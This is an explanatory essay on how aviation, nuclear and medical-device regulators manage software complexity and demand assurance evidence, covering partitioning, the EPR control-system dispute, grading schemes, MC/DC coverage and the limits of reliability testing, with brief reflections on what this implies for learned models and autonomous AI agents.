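# Managing software complexity in aerospace, nuclear power and medical devices, and what it teaches about autonomous AI

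## What software problem do aircraft, reactors and medical devices share?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It moves an airliner's control surfaces, shuts down a nuclear reactor when temperature or pressure goes out of range, and sets the rate at which an infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. Wallace, Ippolito and Kuhn (1992), in *High Integrity Software Standards and Guidelines*, used a wider term, "high integrity software", for software that people must trust to work dependably in a critical function, and they listed reactor safety systems, medical devices and air traffic control together. They wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors and wanted to know whether standards from other fields would suit its own. They chose ten of more than 50 documents for close study, including the aviation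 software standard of the time, and found that none met all of their criteria.

All three industries have difficulty producing evidence that their software is safe. Engineers can show that a wing spar or a pressure vessel is strong enough because materials wear and break at rates known from records, and behave smoothly between tested loads. Neither is true of software, so its assurance (the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a claim, here that a system is safe) needs a different basis.

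### Nothing to wear out

Engineers call hardware failures such as a corroded relay, a worn bearing or an overheated memory chip random faults. No one can predict when a particular bearing will seize, but the records of ten thousand bearings give a usable failure rate. A designer can also fit a spare, because two bearings seldom seize at the same time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) lists the ways in which software differs from a physical part. Software is easy to copy perfectly but hard to get right in the first place, so the great majority of its problems originate in design and development. The document mostly still stands, as FDA has replaced only its section on factory and quality-system software. In software "there's nothing to go wrong but the design," as Butler and Johnson of NASA's Langley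 Research Center wrote in *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software* (1993).

A mistake in requirements, design or code is a systematic fault, meaning that it produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. A spare running the same program does not help, because both copies fail on the same input at the same time. Software defects also give no warning, unlike a worn bearing that starts to squeal, and they can go unnoticed for years in a part of the program that no customer has used. The FDA points out that software can improve with age as developers find and remove defects, though each repair can introduce new ones.

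Engineers nevertheless speak of software reliability. The US National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) defines it as the probability that a program will operate correctly in a specified environment for a specified time. A program does the same thing every time it meets the same conditions, so the probability comes from the environment, which determines whether and when the conditions that trigger a defect occur. Liu, Ma and Lane's *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (July 2026) still described the reliability of digital plant controls as difficult to quantify, partly because operating experience is so limited.

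Hardware can have systematic faults too. The National Research Council committee extended its conclusions about software to any technology that requires a comparable design effort, including programmable chips, reasoning that a complex design is no simpler in logic gates than in code.

### The gaps between the tests

If a steel beam sags 4 millimetres under 10 tonnes and 8 millimetres under 20, nobody needs to test it at 15. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why. Continuous functions describe the beam, so a small change in the input makes a correspondingly small change in the output. This holds only within the normal operating range, because an overloaded beam bends permanently, but engineers know roughly where that range ends and can keep well inside it.

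Before computers, engineers also built devices that jump between separate states, such as banks of switches, but these had few enough states that engineers could test every one. Computer circuits have far more states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of small blocks and can test each kind of block exhaustively. Parnas argued that software has an enormous number of states and hardly any repetition, and that the mathematics of continuous functions does not apply to it. He did not expect better technology to remove this difference.

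A small change in a program's input can make its output jump. A signed 16-bit counter, for example, can hold values up to 32,767. Tests at 32,000 and 32,767 pass, but on most machines adding one more changes the value to −32,768, and anything the program calculates from it, such as a valve position, jumps as well. Branches produce jumps by design, as when a program runs one block of instructions below a certain altitude and another above it. Even thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row, which is a small number, allow 2³⁰ routes through a program, or a little over a billion. Testing them all at one per second would take 34 years.

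When an analogue controller works at two neighbouring test points, an engineer may normally assume that it works at the points between them. The National Research Council committee warned that a digital controller may give very different results for similar inputs. Butler and Johnson drew the same contrast in a table, listing interpolation as acceptable for classical systems and "unsound" for computers. An equally important row contrasts classical engineers, who build things to withstand more stress than they expect, with programmers, who build to specific assumptions. Doubling a beam's thickness adds a margin against unforeseen loads, but there is no obvious way to add such a margin to a program.

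*Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues, however, that mathematical continuity is relevant to software too. Some programs are clearly continuous. If a program averages ten sensor readings and one reading changes slightly, the average changes even less. But someone has to show that a particular program is continuous, whereas the beam's continuity follows from its physics.

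Changing the code is as risky as changing the input, because one altered line can cause a fault in a distant part of the program. The FDA concludes that software needs more discipline than hardware, although managers may assume it needs less because it is so quick and easy to change.

### Safe in which surroundings?

A program can be free of every defect described so far and still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong. The National Research Council calls software correct if it behaves according to its requirements, and safe if it does nothing that contributes to a hazard. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching down without a command or a drug flowing faster than the patient can tolerate.

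Engineers therefore separate two kinds of check. Verification asks whether the product meets its specification. Validation asks whether the specification is the right one for the people who will use the product. Take an imaginary infusion pump whose specification calls for an alarm when pressure in the tube passes a set limit. Verification shows that the alarm sounds at that limit. Validation asks whether the limit catches a blocked tube soon enough when the patient is a newborn receiving a tiny flow. No amount of checking the code against the document would answer that. (Many textbooks use the two words interchangeably, as FDA notes, which causes some confusion.)

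The problem seems to be validation, at least in aviation. Drawing on long careers in the assurance of critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) claim in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. The claim is sweeping, but it fits their description of the work. They say the industry knows how to check code, though doing so is slow and expensive, while imagining every harmful combination of machine, weather and crew still depends on human skill.

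For the same reason, they insist that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, where the hazards are, and not of software alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they point out, certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It considers software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft and does not certify it separately. Certification here means an authority's formal decision that a product meets the rules. The term can also cover reactor licensing and medical device clearance, though the routes to approval differ.

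### Where the sectors part ways

The three industries operate in quite different settings. The table lists the US regulator for each, and the unit counts are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| | Airliners | Power reactors | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Passengers, crew, people on the ground | Plant workers and the public, possibly over a wide area | Usually one patient at a time, sometimes the user |
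| Who operates it | Licensed pilots | Licensed control-room staff | Clinicians, and often patients at home |
| Is there a safe state? | Only on the ground | Yes: shut down, with cooling running | Depends on the device and the patient |
| How fast? | Minutes to hours | Seconds to stop the chain reaction; cooling must continue long afterwards | The device stops at once, but the patient may not be safe |
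| Continuous or on demand? | Mostly continuous | Control is continuous; protection acts on rare demand | Either: a pump runs continuously, an implanted defibrillator waits |
| Units in use | Tens of thousands | Roughly 400 | From hundreds to millions, by type |
| Who decides | Federal Aviation Administration | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Food and Drug Administration |

A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent or tolerable. Whether a system has one explains much of the rest of the table. A reactor does, so designers can build a separate protection system with a narrow job and comparatively simple software. The National Research Council committee described a digital protection system at the French plant at Chooz that is meant to bring the plant to a safe, stable condition and is separate from the computers that run it day to day. When it is unclear whether the reactor is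 safe, the protection system can shut it down, and a false alarm usually results in lost electricity. The separation is incomplete, though. Fuel goes on giving off heat after shutdown, so pumps and power supplies have to keep working. The ordinary control systems for feedwater, steam and turbines also keep small disturbances from growing into shutdowns or accidents, and if they fail, the protection system may have to act at a bad time.

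An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by shutting it down. An autopilot can disconnect and leave the flying to the crew, but the aircraft must keep flying until it reaches a runway. If it has electronic flight controls, the software that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces must keep working even after a fault. Designers cannot rely entirely on a shutdown system, because it would shut down the function that keeps people alive. The National Research Council committee observed that engineers outside the nuclear field generally draw no fixed line between safety systems and other systems. They ask how each component could contribute to a hazard, and they give preventing hazards priority over responding to them.

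Infusion pumps are a harder case because stopping one ends the danger of an overdose but may create a different danger. A patient in intensive care may depend on a steady flow of a drug that maintains blood pressure, and a pump that stops at every doubtful reading could kill that patient within minutes. The same interruption would be a nuisance for a patient on a slow saline drip. A designer cannot choose the safe response without knowing the drug and the patient. In the scheme that the National Research Council described in 1997, FDA reviewers set the depth of their review partly by the risk of using a device and partly by the risk of not using it.

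Safety also depends on who operates the system. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that trained operators run many critical systems, which were not designed for the untrained public. Home medical devices lack the protection of trained operators. Even trained aircraft crews have been confused when automation changed its operating mode by itself, which the National Research Council committee reported among its main findings from aviation.

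### Learned behaviour and independent action

Everything so far concerns programs that people wrote line by line. To make a trained model, developers instead write a learning procedure and run it on large amounts of example data. The procedure adjusts a great many numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. The weights determine what the model does, but no programmer chose them one by one, and reading them does not reveal a rule the way reading code can.

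A model's weights do not wear out, and every copy has the same ones, so faults in them are systematic. Language models often choose each word partly at random, so the same request may fail today and succeed tomorrow. But the failure still comes from the design and the data, and a spare copy of the model is as likely to fail as the original. Interpolating between tested inputs is also unsafe. Most neural networks are mathematically continuous functions, but a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can change the label that a network assigns to it.

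A general-purpose AI agent is a system that developers build on a broadly trained model and that plans and carries out many kinds of task with software tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Discussions of agents often run together two properties, autonomy and learning. Autonomy means acting without a person; learning means that the behaviour comes from data. A reactor protection system is autonomous, since it shuts the plant down without asking anybody, and it may contain nothing learned. A model that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist to judge has learned its behaviour and acts on nothing. An agent that edits files and sends messages unsupervised combines both properties. (Learning need not continue in use, either. Developers often freeze the weights before release, and the model then stays as it is until somebody replaces it.)

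Autonomy makes assurance harder because it removes the person who might have caught an error in time. Learning also undermines verification. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

General-purpose AI models add another difficulty. The designer of a medical pump knows it will be connected to a patient, but Bloomfield and Rushby, who call themselves outsiders to AI, observe that the makers of broadly trained models intend them as components for a wide range of applications. The makers therefore cannot fully describe the surroundings, list the hazards or validate the safety requirements, which are the steps where aviation has had its failures. Whoever builds the application has to do that work.

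## How do the three sectors keep software simple enough to check?

Nobody can test every behaviour of a large program, so engineers in all three industries try to limit what it does or divide it into parts they can check separately. Both are difficult because customers, operators and scientists ask for more functions with each new design.

### What the task needs and what the design adds

NASA commissioned a study in 2007 after flight software caused problems on several missions, before and after launch. The resulting report, *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009), defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify, which depends partly on the reader. For example, the program that keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way looks well organized to an engineer who knows control theory but may confuse one who doesn't.

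The study separated essential functionality, which comes from the requirements, from incidental complexity, which comes from choices such as architecture and programming language. A Mars lander, for example, has to control its own descent. Engineers can move some of that work from software into hardware, but they cannot remove it without giving up the landing. They can choose the processor, however, and a project that saves money on a cheap one may then spend far more on the software for it.

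Some requirements prove unnecessary when someone questions them. Dvorak gives the example of a demand that a mission deliver 99% of its science data, which can lead to duplicated, cross-connected equipment that is expensive to test. If the scientists could manage with less data, some of that complexity was never necessary. The study therefore called for a written reason beside every requirement, so that engineers could challenge the requirement. It also found that apparent simplifications often just move the complexity elsewhere. When a team leaves out a function because ground controllers can work around its absence, the controllers have to perform extra steps for the rest of the mission and may make a mistake each time.

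### How fast the code has grown

The code on NASA's robotic spacecraft grew roughly tenfold every ten years, from 30 lines on Mariner 6 in 1969 to 545,000 on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in 2005. Dvorak found no such trend at some other NASA centres. At Goddard Space Flight Center, program sizes for selected missions between 1997 and 2009 ranged from 28,400 to 149,500 lines but did not grow steadily. Engineers there had expected this because many of their missions were alike.

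The contrast supports Dvorak's explanation that growth comes mainly from more ambitious missions. A lander cannot wait for instructions from Earth when the signal takes minutes to arrive. A probe out of contact for days has to handle its own faults. Some instruments collect more data than the radio link can carry, so onboard software has to compress it or select what to send.

Airliner software has followed a similar growth curve. In *System Architecture Virtual Integration*, Feiler, Hansson and colleagues (2009) reported that onboard code had doubled every four years since the mid-1990s, which is a little under sixfold per decade. The paper describes SAVI, a programme in which Boeing, Airbus and other organisations wanted to catch design errors earlier. It projected 27 million lines of code for the 2010s, at a cost of more than $10 billion. Growth was uneven between models. According to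 *Exponential system complexity*, a summary by AVSI, the industry institute that launched SAVI, the Airbus A320 had twice the code of the A310 five years earlier, while the Boeing 777 had 21 times that of the 757 a decade earlier.

Line counts are a crude measure of complexity. Some projects count comments or tool-generated code and others don't, and a short program can be harder to understand than a long one. Size still matters, because according to Dvorak even an exceptionally good development process leaves about one defect in every 10,000 lines. At that rate, 27 million lines would contain about 2,700 defects.

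### Partitions in aircraft computers

Older airliners had separate computers for separate functions, so a faulty program in one could not overwrite the memory of another. But each computer needed its own space, wiring and power. Manufacturers have since moved to integrated modular avionics, in which one computer hosts many functions, and they now have to recreate the separation that separate computers provided.

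Aerospace engineers keep functions that share a computer from interfering with each other by partitioning them, under an industry standard called ARINC 653. For example, one computer might run a fuel display, the cabin air controls and a maintenance log. Before the aircraft flies, engineers write a table that gives each function its own region of memory and its own slots in a repeating schedule, perhaps 40, 30 and 10 milliseconds out of every 100. In flight, the processor's hardware blocks any function from writing outside its region. When a slot ends, the operating system suspends the function, even in the middle of a calculation, and starts the next. Functions can exchange data only through channels listed in the table. If the maintenance log gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 10 milliseconds, and the fuel display keeps running.

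The supplier of the fuel display can therefore test it without the other two functions, provided that the test computer gives it the same memory and time. Functions of different criticality can also share a computer. (Criticality is a grade for software that reflects the worst harm its failure could cause.)

Showing that software functions do not interfere with each other can greatly reduce testing. Suppose a computer hosts ten functions, and each can be off, starting, running or failed. If any function might affect any other, testers have to consider 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of modes. At one minute each, that would take about two years of nonstop testing. If engineers can show that two groups of five functions do not affect each other, testers can check each group separately. That reduces the total to 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048, combinations, which would take about 34 hours.

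Even a small connection between the groups reduces the saving. If one group sends the other a status message with four possible values, the receiving group has 4⁶ combinations instead of 4⁵, and the total rises to 5,120. When messages go both ways, testers also have to consider loops in which each group reacts to the other's reaction.

Showing that functions do not interfere with each other takes a lot of work. All the functions depend on the same operating system and memory hardware, so engineers have to assure these to the standard of the most critical function on the computer. They also have to work out the longest time each function could need and reserve that much, although the function will usually finish sooner.

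Partitions don't prevent all interference. Feiler and colleagues describe devices that copy data into memory without going through the processor. While copying, they compete with the running program for access to memory, which may slow the program within its own slot. A second problem affects flight control. Engineers can correctly calculate that every task will meet its deadline, but the calculation doesn't show whether the program will read its sensors at regular intervals, and even slight irregularity can make the aircraft's control less stable.

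SAVI's remedy was to model the whole architecture before anyone built it. Feiler and colleagues report that 70% of faults enter a project early, and that 80% of those are not found until integration testing or later, when a repair costs at least 16 times as much. In a two-month trial, the team built a model of an aircraft and showed that it could expose mismatches between suppliers, such as different units of measurement. Because the team made the model for the demonstration, the trial is little evidence of how many faults the method would catch on a real programme.

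Models are more trustworthy when the system is easy to model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest designing systems this way, for example by making events happen at set times instead of whenever something triggers them. Nuclear engineers have applied that idea extensively.

### Fixed cycles in reactor protection

Engineers separate a reactor's protection system from its ordinary controls and also write the protection code under strict rules. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) sets out rules that regulators and technical advisers from nine countries have agreed on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes part in the task force's meetings but does not endorse the document for its own regulatory use.

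A typical protection program reads its sensors, compares the readings with limits, sets its outputs and starts again. The task force wants the code to follow a direct and fixed sequence as far as possible. It accepts interrupts, which make a processor pause one task to run another, only where they simplify the program significantly. It bans dynamic memory allocation, in which a program reserves more memory as it runs, so that an analyst can know in advance where the program stores each value and that there is enough memory for it.

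The program should also store as little as possible from one cycle to the next. If it stores nothing, its output depends only on the present inputs. But if its output depends on which of four states the plant was in during each of the last ten cycles, the tester again has 4¹⁰ cases to check, this time histories instead of combinations.

The task force says the software design should contain nothing unnecessary. Even safety mechanisms for surviving faults must not add needless complexity, because they can fail too. Bought-in software usually comes with functions that the plant does not need. The plant's operator must verify that nothing can trigger them in a way that harms the functions it does need, and that leaving them unused is safe, because an unused function might, for instance, have provided useful diagnostics.

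Regulators cannot simply set a limit on complexity. MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), a statement from a forum of national nuclear regulators, calls simplicity a fundamental principle but says it has no objective definition. Few regulations address simplicity directly. Instead, regulators require developers to show that a system is testable, or that it is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same inputs in the same way. An over-complicated design tends to fail such a requirement, so no one has to measure its complexity. The task force, for example, requires tests that exercise every line of code, and an architecture that plant staff can test periodically in service without making it less reliable.

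Sweden is more cautious about software in general. Guerra, Hinde and Phillips (2022), in *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components*, report that Sweden discourages programmable electronics in systems important to safety, though plants may use them if they justify it. Plants often justify a digital device by pairing it with an analogue device that does the same job. Avoiding software altogether is becoming harder, they note, because manufacturers may no longer offer devices without it.

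### The EPR dispute

The French company Areva designed the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor. By 2009 one was under construction in Finland and another in France, and Britain was assessing the design. Finland's regulator raised questions about the reactor's control systems in December 2008, followed by Britain's in April 2009 and France's in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*.

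Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, objected in a 2009 letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*, that the reactor's architecture "appears overly complex". The reactor relied on two closely linked computer-based systems that the same company had originally developed. It also had many connections between its most critical systems (Class 1) and those of lower classes.

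HSE had serious reservations about letting lower-class systems send commands to higher-class ones. British practice was to let data flow only outwards from a safety system. If an ordinary control computer can send a signal that blocks a protective action, a fault in that computer may stop the reactor from shutting down. Assessors would then have to examine the control computer, with all its extra functions, as strictly as the protection system, so separating the two would no longer save them any work.

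Interconnection also made the reliability figures less credible. Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. Areva and its partner EDF claimed one in 100,000 for the main system and one in 10,000 for its backup. Multiplying these gives one in a billion, but this is valid only if the two systems fail independently. HSE replied that nuclear guidance normally allows a claim of no better than one in 10,000 for a single computer-based system. At Sizewell B, an existing British plant, the claim was one in ten million for a computer system combined with a non-computer one.

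In November the three regulators took the unusual step of objecting together. HSE, ASN and STUK's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) criticised "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the control and safety systems. The regulators reasoned that a safety system meant to protect against the failure of a control system should not fail along with it. Areva pointed out that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the reactor, and HSE did not consider the objection a reason to stop its assessment from moving to the next stage.

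World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* describes how the companies then changed the British design. Network communication between the safety and control systems would run one way, from Class 1 to the lower classes. The main control room would get a Class 1 panel that included simple, hard-wired technology, and the remote shutdown station would get a similar panel. Important control systems would meet Class 2 standards instead of Class 3. The companies also lowered their reliability claims for the computers and added a safety system without computers to compensate. HSE closed the issue but left some actions outstanding, which it called very challenging.

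The trouble lay in how designers had connected the systems. The individual programs do not seem to have been at fault. MDEP reported that, by 2020, no regulator had found a significant issue with the protection system's digital platform or with the application software they had reviewed for it, though the British had not yet received that software.

In the original design, those connections included more than data links, since lower-class systems also controlled the heating and ventilation of some higher-class equipment. A one-way cable cannot stop a computer from overheating when a less critical system turns off its cooling. MDEP also warned that backups improve safety only if they do not overcomplicate the design and its maintenance. In regulators' experience, errors in maintenance or calibration caused most of the faults that safety systems had in common, and each backup adds more equipment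 to maintain and calibrate.

### Segregation inside a medical device

Medical device manufacturers use a similar method on a smaller scale. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, has three safety classes. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, and Class A is for software that poses no unacceptable risk. Manufacturers divide the software into parts called items, and each item takes the class of the whole unless the manufacturer can justify a lower one.

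A lower class means less work, so manufacturers have a reason to keep the dangerous part small. For Class C software, they must identify any segregation between items that is essential to controlling risk and say how they will make sure it works. The standard gives the example of running items on separate processors that share no resources, but it allows other means if the design makes them effective.

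An infusion pump could have one processor for the motor and another for the touchscreen, records and wireless link. If the screen froze, the motor would keep running at the rate the nurse had set. But the nurse sets that rate on the screen, so at least one number has to pass from the less critical processor to the more critical one. The motor's processor needs to check that number itself, and the manufacturer has to treat the screen's role in setting the dose as critical too.

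Connecting the pump to a hospital network makes the limits of segregation clearer. Many hospitals send their pumps a drug library, a list of permitted doses. If a pharmacist enters a wrong limit, it reaches the pump in the correct format through a permitted channel. The segregation has worked as designed, because no item has interfered with another, but the pump will accept a dangerous dose. An intruder on the network could also send a wrong limit deliberately. The manufacturer controls neither the server nor the network, and may not know when the hospital changes them.

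The pump cannot use outgoing-only communication, which helped to settle the EPR dispute, because it has to receive its library. It can check that the library comes from the right sender and has arrived intact, but these checks do not show whether the doses are right.

### Who pays for simplicity?

The drug library is also the strongest reason to doubt that fewer functions always make a system safer. It adds software, a server and a network, and it catches the error when a nurse types 50 instead of 5. Terrain warning systems on airliners need sensors, a map database and a good deal of code, and they have saved aircraft from flying into mountains. Dvorak makes the same argument about spacecraft, where a workaround that controllers routinely perform by hand can put a mission at much greater risk than onboard software that does the job automatically.

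A committee of the US National Academies had covered much of this two years earlier, in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It argued that highly dependable software has to be simple, even with better tools. The committee conceded that simplicity is difficult and expensive to achieve, but judged it well worth the expense. It was mainly concerned with simplicity in the critical functions and in how parts of a system interact. A pump can therefore have a drug library, provided that its manufacturer bears the expense of keeping the library from interfering with the control of the motor.

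Keeping software simple requires projects to spend money early for a benefit that comes later. Dvorak recommended spending a larger share of a project's money on analysing the architecture before anyone writes code. But he found that pressure on budgets and schedules led managers to cut activities other than producing code. NASA's project managers also had no incentive to make improvements for the benefit of later missions.

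## How much evidence is demanded, and why is testing not enough?

Regulators want evidence that software works, however simple it is. Producing that evidence is expensive, so all three sectors grade software by the harm its failure could cause and demand more evidence where the potential harm is greater. On an airliner, the flight control software gets far more scrutiny than the cabin entertainment software.

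The grade depends mainly on how bad a failure would be, and much less on how likely it is. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software explains that software failures are hard to predict. Under IEC 62304, the medical software standard, a manufacturer choosing a safety class must assume the software will fail and then work out what would happen to the patient.

### Four ways of grading software

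| Scheme | Grades, strictest first | What puts software in the strictest grade |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aviation) | A, B, C, D, E | Failure could be catastrophic, usually meaning the loss of the aircraft |
| IEC 61226 (nuclear) | A, B, C, unclassified | The plant depends on the function for safety, as with an emergency shutdown |
| IEC 62304 (medical) | C, B, A | Failure could contribute to death or serious injury |
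| FDA documentation levels (medical) | Enhanced, Basic | Failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, before counting any safeguards |

The letter grades can mislead anyone who moves between sectors, because A is the strictest grade for aircraft and reactors but the most lenient for medical devices. No official table converts one scheme into another. Even within the nuclear industry, Nevalainen, Halminen and colleagues found no clear compatibility between the classifications in different standards (*Certification of software in safety-critical I&C systems of nuclear power plants*).

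Aircraft manufacturers normally follow the standard DO-178C to get their software accepted. Its levels match the design assurance levels (DALs) that engineers assign to the aircraft's functions. For each level, the standard lists objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, such as source code that complies with the design.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
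|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The largest step is between Levels D and C. At Level D, developers mostly test the program from the outside against its requirements. From Level C upwards, they also have to examine its design and code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires someone other than the author to check twelve more objectives than Level B does.

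In nuclear power, IEC 61226 sorts a plant's functions into categories, and other standards set out the evidence for each category. *Comparison of software safety standards IEC 61508-3 and IEC 62138* (Teikari and Nevalainen, 2014) lists IEC 60880 for software for category A functions and IEC 62138 for categories B and C. The task force expects software in the highest class to meet every mandatory requirement of IEC 60880, but it allows exceptions when the software doesn't have to be very reliable. Its example is a radiation detector used as a last means of noticing a coolant leak that the protection system has missed. If the plant's safety analysis requires the detector to work only nine times in ten, or at most 99 times in 100, regulators may relax some of the rules.

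Medical device manufacturers deal with two schemes. IEC 62304 determines how much work they do. Class A software needs requirements and system tests, Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on individual software units, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit. The FDA's levels determine how much of this work the manufacturer sends to the reviewer. In 2023 the agency replaced its three older levels with two, Basic and Enhanced. A Basic submission includes a full report on tests of the complete system, and an Enhanced one adds the design specification and the detailed results of lower-level tests.

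The two medical schemes can grade the same product differently. Suppose an infusion pump has a mechanical valve that limits the flow whatever the software does. IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer take the valve into account when it chooses a class, so the software may fall below Class C. The FDA considers the risk before any safeguards are applied, so the submission would still need Enhanced documentation.

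The task force holds that software's grade determines how much checking it takes to become confident enough in the software for its job. It rejects the idea that a lower grade permits worse software, because nobody can measure the quality of a program or set it to a chosen level. Regulators may relax the rules on matters such as documentation or the independence of the checkers, but never those on the safety function itself.

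### What the strictest grades add

Traceability is a set of links from each requirement to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it. For example, a pump might have the requirement "stop the motor within two seconds of detecting air in the tube". The developer would link that sentence to a part of the design, a few lines of code and a test that injects an air bubble. Developers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody has considered.

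The links become more detailed as the grade rises, though none of them shows that the requirement itself is right. At Level D, DO-178C only requires developers to trace the software's requirements to those of the larger system. From Level C upwards, they must also trace the software's requirements to the source code, and at Level A they must account for any machine instructions the compiler added with no counterpart in the source. In the task force's example of graded requirements for nuclear plants, developers of less critical software have to identify the safety-related functions in the specification, while developers of the most critical software have to trace the specification through the whole development. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers of Class B and C software to trace each hazard to the part of the software that could cause it, the measure that controls it and the check that the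 measure works.

Independent checking is useful because a programmer who misreads a requirement will probably write a test with the same misreading, and the code will pass. In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than the author does the check. For the most critical nuclear software, the task force requires a separate verification team and a written record of any exchange between the two teams that might affect the results. Testers must write down the expected result before they run a test, so that they can't look at a strange output and decide it was probably intended. They may report a problem but may not recommend a design change. IEC 62304 is looser and doesn't require a separate team even for Class C.

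Britain requires two separate lines of evidence for nuclear software, which Guerra and colleagues describe as "legs". In the first, called production excellence, the supplier shows that it specified, built and tested the system well. In the second, a team independent of the supplier checks the finished software and assesses the test programme. If the first leg has weaknesses, extra work is needed to compensate for them.

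Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. It shows testers what they have missed, so low coverage is more informative than high coverage. For nuclear safety systems, the task force wants tests to exercise every line and every call between modules, and to try values on both sides of every input boundary. IEC 62304 sets no coverage figure and leaves manufacturers to choose and justify their own criteria. Aviation has the most demanding measure of structural coverage.

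### Four tests instead of eight

That measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. An invented rule for ground spoilers can illustrate it. These panels rise from an airliner's wings after landing to reduce lift and keep the wheels firmly on the runway. Under the rule, the spoilers rise if the pilot has armed them (A) and the wheels are either carrying weight (B) or spinning (C). In code, the decision is "A and (B or C)".

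Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. Ordinary decision coverage needs only two tests, one in which the spoilers rise and one in which they don't. A tester could try "yes" for all three conditions and then "no" for all three. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had left out condition B.

MC/DC also requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same, which can be done with four tests.

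| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 conditions, a tester may need as few as 21 tests instead of 1,048,576.

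Full MC/DC shows that every condition in the code affects its decision and that the tests have exercised that effect. Under DO-178C, developers write their tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If a condition never changed an outcome during testing, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the developers wrote code that no requirement calls for. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement, such as "We performed MC/DC testing and discovered no errors", from the useful claim, "We have no unreachable code". Inferring the claim from the measurement requires an argument about what MC/DC can reveal.

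MC/DC does not prove that the decision is right. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the faulty code raises the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, even if the pilot has not armed them. Just after take-off the wheels are still spinning, so the spoilers would rise when the aircraft most needs lift. The tester could have caught the mistake, still with only four tests, by changing A while the wheels were spinning with no weight on them.

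MC/DC also cannot reveal a condition that the rule should have included and doesn't. Nor does it involve running the program for long, so it can miss a counter that overflows after eight months. (For a neural network, whose behaviour is in its weights, a few inputs may execute every line of code and reveal very little.)

### 340,000 years without a failure

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate, and coverage does not show whether software meets it. A catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, usually written as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that this limit is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so if each had a much weaker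 target, their combined failures would soon cause crashes.

Testing could in principle show that a program meets the target. Suppose the program fails at random moments, at an average rate of *r* per hour in realistic use. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than *r*, testers have to run it for so long that a program with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

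e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *rt* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and *t* = 3.0/*r*

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, *t* is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years.

The result has two separate numbers, the failure rate and the confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want every assurance argument to say both how safe the system is and how sure the assessors are. They interpret 95% confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

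Ten computers running for a year without a failure provide about 88,000 hours of evidence. By the same formula, this supports a failure rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 34,000 times worse than the target. If the program fails once and the developers leave it unchanged, the test time they need rises from 3.0/*r* to 4.7/*r*. If they repair it, they have a new program, and strictly they should start the test again. The calculation does not depend on who or what wrote the program, so it also limits what tests of an AI agent can show.

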